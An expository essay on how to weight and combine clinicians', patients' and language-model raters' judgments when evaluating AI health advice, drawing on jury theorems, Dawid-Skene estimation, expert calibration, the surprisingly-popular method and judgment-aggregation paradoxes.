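If three clinicians are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Nine lay raters who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority about 73% of the time, and it would take nearly 60 of them to match the three clinicians. (All these accuracies are invented.)

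When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each lay rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 27% of the time with nine raters, 15% with 25, and about 2% with 101. *Odds Law* (2026) describes this as a phase transition at one half. People who are fairly accurate in general can still be wrong more often than right on a question with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether relief from an antacid rules out heart trouble.

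Adding less accurate raters can lower the majority's accuracy even when every rater is right more than half the time. If two lay raters with 60% accuracy join the three clinicians and all five votes count equally, the majority's accuracy drops from 94% to 91%. Dropping the lay raters or giving their votes the right weight would prevent this.

### The best weights for independent raters

Suppose the raters in group $R$ reject an answer and those in group $A$ accept it, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If the answer should be rejected, everyone in $R$ is right and everyone in $A$ is wrong. If it should be accepted, the reverse is true. For independent raters, the probability of a set of votes is the product of the individual probabilities, so the votes favour rejection by a ratio of

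$$\frac{\prod_{i\in R} p_i \prod_{i\in A} (1-p_i)}{\prod_{i\in R} (1-p_i) \prod_{i\in A} p_i} = \frac{\prod_{i\in R} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}{\prod_{i\in A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each rater's vote then has a weight of

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the side with the larger total wins. If neither verdict was more likely before the vote, no other way of using the votes is right more often. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which uses these weights to combine models, credits them to Nitzan and Paroush. Shapley and Grofman also derived them in the 1980s.

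A rater who is right 50% of the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. When all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for panels of language models.

In the chest-tightness example, suppose there is one correct verdict on whether the answer is acceptable, clinicians are right 85% of the time, and lay raters are right 60% of the time. A clinician's vote then weighs 1.73 and a lay rater's 0.41. Three clinicians and four lay raters rejected the answer, for a total of 6.83. One clinician and 12 lay raters accepted it, for a total of 6.60. The answer fails, although 13 of the 20 raters accepted it.

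The result is close because the two groups provide strong evidence in opposite directions. When raters are equally accurate, the probability that their majority is right depends only on $d$, the number of votes by which it wins. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

The clinicians' 3–1 vote alone would make rejection 97% likely to be right, and the lay raters' 12–4 vote alone would make acceptance 96% likely to be right. Together, the two votes make rejection 56% likely to be right.

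That figure depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the lay raters.

| Lay accuracy | Weight of a lay vote | Total for rejecting | Total for accepting | Probability that rejecting is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 5.20 | 1.73 | 97% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 6.01 | 4.14 | 87% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 6.83 | 6.60 | 56% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 7.68 | 9.16 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 8.59 | 11.90 | 4% |

The verdict reverses if lay accuracy rises above about 60.7%, or if it stays at 60% and clinicians' accuracy falls below about 83.5%. To tell 60% from 60.7% with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need around 20,000 lay judgments on questions with known answers. Lay raters' success at spotting faults also varies by far more than 0.7 percentage points across kinds of fault.

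The decision also depends on how often the evaluator expects the system's answers to be acceptable and how bad they consider each kind of error. If 80% of the answers are acceptable, the total for accepting rises by 1.39, and the probability that rejecting is right falls to 24%. An evaluator who considers accepting an unsafe answer four times as bad as rejecting a safe one should still reject.

Weighting raters by accuracy also raises a question of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund opposes rule by the most competent because nobody can establish people's competence beyond reasonable doubt. Weighting doesn't exclude anyone, but a patient whose vote counts for less than a quarter of a clinician's could reasonably ask where the 60% came from.

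Weights change when there are more than two options, as when raters choose between an ambulance, an emergency department, a doctor's appointment tomorrow and one next week. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which combines language models' answers, uses a version of the formula for this case:

$$w_i = \log\frac{m\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of wrong options. With three wrong options, a rater who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of 0.69 instead of a negative weight, because raters who err independently will often choose different wrong options. The formula assumes that raters who err are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, which is doubtful for medical advice.

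### What shared mistakes do

Raters who never talk to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret ballots don't make votes statistically independent, because people who have seen the same evidence or learned the same ideas tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose each lay rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but something misleads them on a quarter of the answers. They are right 30% of the time on those answers and 70% of the time on the rest. The next table compares this case with one where the lay raters' errors are independent. In both cases, the clinicians are right 85% of the time and their errors are independent.

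| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One lay rater is right | 60% | 60% |
| A majority of 9 lay raters is right | 73% | 70% |
| A majority of 101 lay raters is right | 98% | 75% |
| Odds for accepting after the 12–4 lay vote | 26 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Probability that rejecting is right after all 20 votes | 56% | 91% |

When lay raters share errors, adding more of them soon stops helping. A huge majority shows what lay raters think, but there is still a one in four chance that the answer is the kind that misleads them. All 16 lay raters together provide less evidence than one clinician, whose vote shifts the odds by a factor of 5.7. An evaluator who knew each rater's exact accuracy but assumed their errors were independent would be nearly undecided in a case where rejecting the answer is 91% likely to be right.

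Clinicians share mistakes too. In Pfohl and colleagues' study, four of five physicians missed the skin-thickness myth. If clinicians' errors are correlated, the formula also overstates the strength of the evidence from their 3–1 vote. Adding a patient may then be more useful than adding a fifth clinician, even if the patient is less accurate, provided that patients make different mistakes from clinicians.

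### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Evaluators rarely have an answer key for checking raters' accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy from the ratings alone. Their model estimates how common each true verdict is and how often each rater gives each verdict when a particular one is true. It can therefore represent a rater who is good at recognising correct answers but bad at catching false ones.

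The procedure starts with a guess at the true verdicts, usually the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict for each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

An invented example shows one round. Two clinicians and five lay raters judge whether 100 answers are medically correct. The clinicians are always right.

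- Sixty answers are correct. Each lay rater wrongly rejects four of them, and no two lay raters reject the same one.
- Twenty answers contain an obvious error. Each lay rater misses two of them, again all different.
- Twenty answers contain the antacid claim. All five lay raters accept these, and both clinicians reject them.

The majority vote gets the first two groups right and the third wrong, so it labels 80 answers correct and 20 incorrect. Comparing the raters' judgments with those labels gives the following estimates.

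| | Says "correct" when the label is "correct" | Says "incorrect" when the label is "incorrect" | Overall agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinician | 75% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Each lay rater | 95% | 90% | 94% | 74% |

The clinicians look worse than the lay raters because they rejected the 20 antacid answers. The procedure now recalculates the probability that one of those answers is correct. Two clinicians rejected it and five lay raters accepted it, so the odds are

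$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.95^5}{0.20 \times 1.00^2 \times 0.10^5} \approx 19{,}000$$

The vote was 5 to 2, but after one round the odds in favour of the false claim are 19,000 to 1. Later rounds change little. Trying other starting points and keeping the solution that best fits the votes doesn't help either, because the wrong estimates of these raters' accuracy fit the votes better than the true ones. The model assumes that raters err independently, so it treats the lay raters' agreement on the antacid answers as strong evidence that they are right.

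In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) warned about this in medical testing. Observers with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients, which can make an observer who doesn't share their errors look less skilful. Torrance (1994) found that the method underestimates the error rates of observers whose errors are linked and overestimates those of independent observers.

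Walter and Irwig's example is harder to interpret than the invented one. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases, while the others missed 24% and 25%. Walter and Irwig note that this radiologist may have been less accurate or may have used different diagnostic criteria, and that the other two may have shared errors. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. The difference between the radiologists is also uncertain, because only about 5% of the men had the condition and the standard error of the 36% estimate is 17 percentage points.

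The method needs a lot of data. With two raters who judge the same items, it has five unknowns and only three independent numbers to estimate them from. Three raters are enough for yes/no verdicts, but HealthBench's median case has two. Overlapping pairs of graders can supply some of the missing information. Small samples also tend to produce error rates of exactly 0% or 100% (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). In the invented example, the estimate of 100% means that if either clinician calls an answer correct, no number of other votes can change the verdict to incorrect. Pullin and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with a mild assumption that raters are better than chance.

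Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured the effect of sample size using 100 random panels of five language models, which rated news summaries, conversational replies and translations. Ahn then compared each method's combined scores with human ratings, using a correlation that equals 1 when both put the items in the same order.

| Items rated | Plain average | Dawid and Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 summaries | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
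| 1,600 summaries | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 50 conversation replies | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| 360 conversation replies | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| 50 translations | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain average on all three tasks. Several studies that compare clinicians with lay raters have only 50 or 60 items, so the plain average may well be the better choice for them. Ahn's own method, AGORA, performed best in every row of the results table. It treats the rating scale as ordered and, on a five-point scale, estimates five numbers per rater, compared with 20 for Dawid and Skene's method.

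The gains over a plain average are small, at most 0.027. Dropping the model that agreed least with the others gave most of the improvement on summaries. Doing the same on a mixed panel of clinicians and lay raters would be risky, because the person who agrees least could be the only expert. Ahn warns that AGORA reproduces any bias that all its raters share, and advises against using it to replace human evaluation when the stakes are high.

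### Testing raters on known answers

An evaluator can avoid treating a shared mistake as the truth by testing raters on questions whose answers are known. Roger Cooke's "classical model" does this for experts who estimate uncertain quantities. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Some of the quantities are calibration questions. The experts don't know the true values of these when they answer, but the analyst will learn them.

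The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is high when true values fall outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should, and information is high when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts each. Performance weights did better in 32 studies on the same calibration questions used to set them, a test that favored them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be 0.001. The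 typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had slightly lower statistical accuracy. The advantage also depended on how many calibration questions were used to set the weights. With only 20% of them, performance weights did better in just 19 of the 33 studies.

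Researchers have argued for years about how to run such tests. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage among 28 studies but no significant advantage among 40.

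Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. The objection is serious when there are few questions. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. Removing a result therefore shifts weight away from the expert who gave it the higher probability.

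Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the favourable comparison, which measures success by the model's own score. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, covering 62 studies, gives some support using a different measure. The performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions. Overall, the evidence favours performance weights when there are enough good calibration questions.

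An evaluator of AI answers could apply the same idea by including some answers with known errors among those to be rated. Yes/no verdicts need a simpler score than Cooke's. A short test gives only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. A clinician who judges 17 of 20 test answers correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy between 64% and 95%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.6 and 2.9. Pooling results across a group gives a steadier estimate but assumes its members are similarly accurate. The test answers also have to resemble the other answers being rated, since a rater who catches wrong doses may still miss a false claim about antacids.

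Researchers have started to use test-based weights for language models too. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combines three models' marks in four ways, including weighting each model by its accuracy on work set aside for testing. It also examines whether models from different companies make independent errors.

### Answers more popular than people predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that needs no record of people's past accuracy. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

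The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, so the method selects "no".

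The antacid claim could work the same way. Suppose 65 of 100 raters think that relief from an antacid rules out heart trouble, and they expect 85% of the panel to agree. The other 35 know that the belief is common and expect 75% of the panel to hold it. The average prediction is

$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 75\% = 81.5\%$$

Only 65% actually hold the belief, so the method rejects it. Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably reject it, because the people who are wrong may be as confident as those who are right.

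To see why the method works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People who know these rates but not the true answer will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, the actual share will be close to 60%, which is below the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough ideally rational respondents, the method finds the answer that the available evidence best supports, so it can't correct a belief that nobody on the panel has reason to doubt.

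They tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions where people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The state capitals test was unusually favourable because it asked whether each state's largest city was its capital, which is often a tempting wrong answer.

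In the most relevant test for health, 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 pictures were benign or malignant, and biopsies provided the correct answers. The method agreed with the biopsies more closely than majority voting did, so predictions can add information even when every rater is a specialist.

The art test shows why a majority can be less accurate than its members. Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than 30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. A majority of raters could miss rare dangers in a similar way. If most chest pain turns out to be harmless, each rater may lean towards reassurance, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every rater.

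The method can't be applied to the 20 votes on the chest-tightness answer because the raters weren't asked for predictions. A new study would need one extra question per item to use it. Raters could manipulate the method by predicting little support for the answer they favour, although paying for accurate predictions reduces the incentive. It may also work poorly when the raters are language models, as *Beyond Majority Voting* found that it did worse than a majority vote with them.

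### Questions without a correct answer

All these methods assume that one verdict is correct, but they would still produce a result when raters disagree about standards. Suppose 45% of raters want to send everyone with new chest tightness to an emergency department, but the panel predicted that only 30% would. Prelec and colleagues' method would choose that policy, although we would know only that people had underestimated its support.

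Methods that infer accuracy from agreement would treat raters with unusual standards as unreliable. AGORA gives little weight to a rater who scores almost every item the same, so Rater C, the psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who almost always gave a 2 for boundaries, would have little effect on the combined score. That score would mostly reflect the other two psychiatrists' standards and would not show that Rater C had objected to nearly every answer.

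Accuracy becomes meaningful again if people agree on a standard before they rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems can apply to a standard that a society has constructed, as long as it did so before the vote. A rubric can be such a standard. If it requires an answer to tell the user to get emergency care now, raters can be right or wrong about whether the answer does so, and weighting raters by accuracy can help settle that question.

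## Combining several criteria and dividing them between groups

Suppose an answer passes only if it is both accurate and understandable, and three people rate it.

| Rater | Accurate? | Understandable? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three raters find the answer accurate and two find it understandable, but only the first rater finds it both. The other two would each fail it for missing one criterion. A majority would therefore fail an answer that majorities find accurate and understandable, even though no rater has reasoned badly.

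List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. If they vote like the three raters, a majority finds that the contract was valid and a majority finds that it was breached, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

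If an evaluator counts the raters' votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, the answer passes. If the evaluator instead counts each rater's overall verdict, it fails. Adding criteria can make the two methods disagree more. If the answer must also be kind, and each of the three raters objects to a different criterion, then every criterion passes by two votes to one, but all three raters would fail the answer.

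When the criteria are matters of fact, we can ask which method is right more often. Suppose each of three raters is right 80% of the time on each criterion, and their mistakes are independent.

| The answer is in fact | Passes when raters vote on each criterion | Passes when raters vote on the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and understandable | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of the two | 9% | 7% |
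| Neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the overall verdict lets through slightly fewer faulty answers but fails many more good ones. If each faulty answer has one fault, and good and faulty answers are equally common, this method is better only when passing a faulty answer is more than four times as bad as failing a good one. That could well be true of advice about chest pain.

Rubrics that add up points can avoid the dilemma. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most rubric systems still use a weighted sum, as HealthBench does. If each criterion above is worth one point, the raters' totals are 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.33. Averaging each criterion across raters first gives two-thirds of a point for each, which adds up to the same score. Whether raters or criteria are combined first matters when the evaluator takes a majority vote on each criterion, which would give this answer the full 2 points.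 It also matters when the evaluator sets a pass mark, as ClinConsensus and PhysicianBench do.

### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

The difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. List and Pettit consider a group that judges at least two independent statements, together with the statement that both are true and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept either a statement or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The group's judgments should have the same three properties, and List and Pettit ask for a procedure that meets three conditions:

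- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the raters swap judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: if everyone judges two statements alike, the group does too, and the group's judgments depend on individual ones in the same way in every case.

They prove that no procedure meets all three. The table above shows why for three raters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. "Accurate", "understandable" and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "inaccurate", "not understandable" and "both accurate and understandable", which is also contradictory.

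With an even number of raters, a tie is enough to make the combined judgment contradictory or incomplete. When two graders split on one criterion, as HealthBench's physicians often did, "met" and "not met" have one supporter each, so the procedure must accept both or neither.

Groups still reach verdicts, so in practice they give up one of the requirements. They can do without universal domain if the raters' views line up. This means that an odd number of raters can be placed in a row so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The middle rater is then in the majority on every statement, so the majority's verdicts are consistent because the middle rater's views are. Raters who differ only in general strictness would line up like this. The three raters above don't, because the second is stricter about clarity and the third about accuracy. Clinicians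 and patients may well differ in the same way.

Evaluators can give up anonymity by letting one person or a small group decide, perhaps only when the votes contradict each other and subject to appeal. They can give up systematicity by treating some statements as prior, voting on those and deriving the rest. List and Pettit think this is promising where people can agree on which statements come first. Rubric users have already agreed to derive the score from the criteria, but they risk publishing a verdict that most of their raters reject. Evaluators can also give up completeness by judging the criteria and leaving the overall verdict open.

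### Arguments for dividing the criteria

A common proposal is that clinicians decide whether an answer is accurate and safe, while patients decide whether it is clear, useful and appropriate in tone. This division violates both anonymity and systematicity.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, describe two reasons why a group might give some members the final say on some questions. Those members may know more about the questions, or the questions may affect them most. The proposal draws on both. Clinicians recognise a wrong dose more reliably than patients do, and the tone of an answer affects patients most because they have to read it. Weighting each rater by overall accuracy can't achieve this, because a clinician's vote that counted triple on doses would also count triple on whether a frightened person finds the reply cold.

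Others would leave the whole rubric to experts. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, a test of AI answers about pancreatic cancer, conclude that human expertise "remains indispensable" for setting evaluation standards. One model in their study defined stage III disease as cancer that has spread to distant organs, which is stage IV. Treatment that aims at a cure may still be possible at stage III, so a patient who believed the model might forgo that treatment. Patients who didn't know the answer was false, and who rated only how clear, kind and useful it seemed, could give it full marks.

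Zhao and colleagues use the stage III example to defend expert rubrics against ones written by a language model, but it applies to patients as well. Relying on a single authority would also avoid the contradictions that List and Pettit describe. But experts are rarely a single authority. Two of the cancer specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only 0.52 when they judged whether answers met the criteria, so a panel of experts would still need a rule for combining its verdicts. Specialists also can't tell whether a patient has understood an explanation just from knowing what stage III means.

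The case for an equal say rests on who bears the consequences. Conitzer and colleagues hold that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect would count. Where developers can't ask everyone, they suggest selecting a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. On this view patients should have a say over safety too, because deciding what is safe enough includes deciding how much risk they should run. The argument is much weaker for questions of fact. Someone at risk of a stroke has a claim to decide how much bleeding is worth accepting to avoid one, but has no special knowledge of how often a drug causes bleeding.

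Conitzer and colleagues also mention schemes in which people can pass their vote to someone else. Patients could vote on tone themselves and pass their vote on drug doses to a clinician they trust. That would produce much the same division of labour, but patients would have chosen it themselves.

### The liberal paradox

Dividing the criteria between groups can produce a verdict that neither group agrees with. Suppose a clinician finds an answer accurate but unclear, and a patient finds it clear but inaccurate. If the clinician decides accuracy and the patient decides clarity, the answer passes on both criteria, even though each of them thinks it fails on one.

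| | Accurate? | Clear? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Divided rule | Yes (clinician decides) | Yes (patient decides) | Yes |

Both would fail the answer, but the divided rule passes it. Dietrich and List give an example with the same structure. Half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half think that emissions exceed the threshold but that this wouldn't cause warming. The second half think that exceeding the threshold would cause warming but that emissions are below it. Everyone rejects the claim that warming will happen, but if the committee defers to the experts on each question, it has to accept that claim.

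Dietrich and List prove that this problem arises for any set of connected statements. A person is decisive on a statement if the group accepts it exactly when that person does, and likewise for its negation. If the statements are connected, no rule can give consistent results for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, make at least two people decisive on at least one statement each, and accept whatever everyone accepts. If the statements aren't connected, some rule meets all three conditions.

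Two statements in a set are linked if one of them (or its negation) contradicts the other (or its negation) once we add other statements from the set that are compatible with each side on its own. The set is connected if every pair is linked. For example, "accurate" and "clear" are compatible by themselves, but they contradict each other once we add "the answer is not both accurate and clear". Any pass rule that requires both therefore links them.

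The proof works the same way as the example. One person accepts the first statement, another accepts the second, and everyone accepts the additions. The group must accept both statements, because each of those two people is decisive on the one they accept. It must also accept the additions, because everyone does, and together these judgments contradict each other.

Larger panels have the same problem. Dietrich and List prove that the result also holds for subgroups, even if a subgroup's judgment prevails only when all its members agree. If four clinicians all found the answer accurate but unclear, and six patients all found it clear but inaccurate, their judgments would reproduce the table, with all ten voting against passing.

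The name comes from Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that letting individuals decide private matters can conflict with what everyone prefers. Dietrich and List derive Sen's result as a special case of theirs.

Overruling a unanimous verdict may be right. Each rater in the table would fail the answer because of a judgment outside their own field. Dietrich and List point out that, for factual statements, whether to overrule depends on how competent people are on each question and whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose "clear" means that most readers would understand the answer, which makes clarity a factual question too. The clinician is right 85% of the time about accuracy and 60% of the time about clarity, and the patient's rates are the reverse. If each quality had a 50% chance beforehand and the errors are independent, the answer is 79% likely to be accurate and 79% likely to be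 clear, so it is 63% likely to be both. Passing it is the better bet if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If each rater were right 75% of the time outside their own field, the chance of both would drop to 43%, and failing the answer would be the better bet.

When the groups disagree about standards, the evaluator has no such calculation to rely on and has to decide whether the patients' authority over tone matters more than a verdict that everyone shares.

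### Ways out of the paradox

The paradox disappears if someone defers. If the patient accepts the clinician's judgment of accuracy, the patient finds the answer both accurate and clear and would pass it, so nobody has to overrule a unanimous verdict. Dietrich and List prove that one person who defers to all the others on their subjects is enough, because the group can adopt that person's judgments, which already match each member's judgments on that member's own subject. Patients may defer readily on drug doses, but less so when a clinician's claim contradicts what has happened to their own bodies.

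It also disappears if someone has no opinion outside their own field. A patient with no view on accuracy has no reason to fail a clear answer. On many rating forms, patients rate only clarity and tone, which hides their views on accuracy from the evaluator but doesn't remove them. Those views can be valuable because clinicians miss errors too, as they did with the skin-thickness myth.

An evaluator can instead publish the clinicians' accuracy score and the patients' clarity score without an overall verdict, so there is no verdict for the scores to contradict. But whoever decides whether to release the system will still have to combine the two scores.

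Dietrich and List's remaining option is to make authority conditional. The rule that divides criteria between groups could apply unless every rater would fail the answer, in which case the answer fails. This requires only one extra question on the form and suits health advice, where wrongly rejecting an answer usually does less damage than wrongly accepting one. Evaluators who find the raters' reasons unacceptable can instead overrule the unanimous verdict, as Sen recommended for some conflicts between rights and preferences.

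### Criteria that mix facts and values

The proposal to divide criteria assumes that each one belongs to a single group, but many don't. Safety, for example, covers more than clinical questions. One definition quoted in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026), a review of tests of AI advice based on people's own health data, requires the system to pose "no risk of emotional, medical, or physical harm" and to avoid diagnoses and prognoses. Patients know more than clinicians about what distresses them, and whether an AI should ever offer a prognosis is a question of standards.

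"Severity of harm", one of the scales that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists used, is harder still to assign. Bad advice can lead to several outcomes, from a wasted evening to a death, so the rater has to consider how likely each is and how bad it would be. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ and $v_k$ is how bad it is. Clinicians have better evidence about the probabilities. How bad it is to live with a damaged heart is partly a question for people who might have to.

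Suppose an answer has only one possible bad outcome. A clinician gives it a 10% probability and rates its badness 40 out of 100, while a patient gives it a 5% probability and rates its badness 80. Both get an expected harm of 4. Combining the clinician's probability with the patient's badness rating gives an expected harm of 8. If the limit is 5, both people would call the answer safe enough, but the combined figure is over the limit. This is a numerical example of the liberal paradox, and here it seems right to overrule them both, because each used one figure of their own where the other person's was more trustworthy.

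Splitting the criterion into parts therefore works better than giving all of it to one group. Many published groupings would make this difficult. The 2025 benchmark *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* puts safety, relevance, guidance and informativeness in a "cognitive" score, and empathy, helpfulness and understanding in an "affective" one. Its human annotators and AI judges rate all seven qualities. If an evaluator instead gave the cognitive qualities to clinicians and the affective ones to patients, patients would not judge whether a reply was relevant to their own problem.

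Criteria also depend on one another. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on medical cases, physicians developed eight criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. If a factual error of a kind typical of language models underlies the diagnosis, conclusion or treatment plan, the answer can score at most 1 on the criteria for those parts. A panel that divides criteria between clinicians and patients would need to decide whether to use a similar cap. If errors found by clinicians cap the usefulness score, clinicians partly control a criterion assigned to patients. Without the cap, a clear but false answer can still get full marks for usefulness.

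### Who sets the points

Rubric authors express their values most directly when they assign points, and physicians and patients can value the same outcomes differently. In the best-known study of this difference, *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents many of these strokes but causes some severe bleeds.

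The interviewers told both groups that, without treatment, 12 in 100 people would have a stroke within two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. Warfarin would cut the strokes to 4. They then varied the number of extra bleeds, alternating between high and low figures, until they found the most that each person would accept in exchange for 8 fewer strokes. On average, patients accepted 17.4 extra bleeds and physicians accepted 10.3. In a separate question that fixed the extra bleeds at 2, 74% of patients would take warfarin to prevent a single stroke, while 38% of physicians would recommend it.

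The true gap in accepted bleeds may have been larger, because the interviewers offered at most 22 extra bleeds and 57% of patients accepted all 22. But the physicians may also have been weighing facts that the patients didn't have. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues, 2008), the protocol for a follow-up study, acknowledges that the first interviews didn't stress the inconvenience of warfarin or the risk of dying from a bleed. Physicians knew about both. In a commentary printed with the 2001 study, Tom Fahey adds that a different person interviewed each group, and that none of the patients had experienced a stroke or a bleed from treatment.

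Alonso-Coello and colleagues convert the results into the number of bleeds accepted per stroke prevented, which is 2.2 for patients and 1.3 for physicians. These ratios can be used to assign points to replies. Suppose a user with atrial fibrillation asks about warfarin. Reply A explains how much the drug lowers the risk of a stroke. Reply B lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care and names the painkillers that make bleeding more likely. Suppose that, per 1,000 readers, A's explanation prevents one stroke and each of B's two pieces of advice prevents one severe bleed. If preventing a bleed is worth 4 points, preventing a stroke is worth about 5 points to the physicians and 9 to the patients.

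| Criterion | Physicians' points | Patients' points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how much warfarin lowers stroke risk | 5 | 9 | Met | Not met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Names painkillers that make bleeding more likely | 4 | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Score with physicians' points | | | 5/13 = 0.38 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Score with patients' points | | | 9/17 = 0.53 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

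Reply B scores higher with the physicians' points and reply A with the patients', although everyone agrees on which criteria each reply meets. Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, found a similar difference with another method. The 152 patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, whereas the 164 physicians considered the two equally important. Switching from one group's weights to the other's would reverse the ranking here too.

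With the values from the follow-up study, reply A would win whether patients or physicians set the points. Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2015), in *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, asked 96 patients and 96 physicians how many extra bleeds they would accept if taking warfarin instead of aspirin prevented three strokes per 100 people. The median was 10 in both groups, or 3.3 per stroke prevented. The planned interviews described the burdens of treatment in more detail than the earlier study did, so part of the earlier gap between patients and physicians may have come from what patients hadn't been told. But the follow-up study also took place in Spain instead of Canada, used a different comparison and allowed much higher answers, so we can't tell which change mattered.

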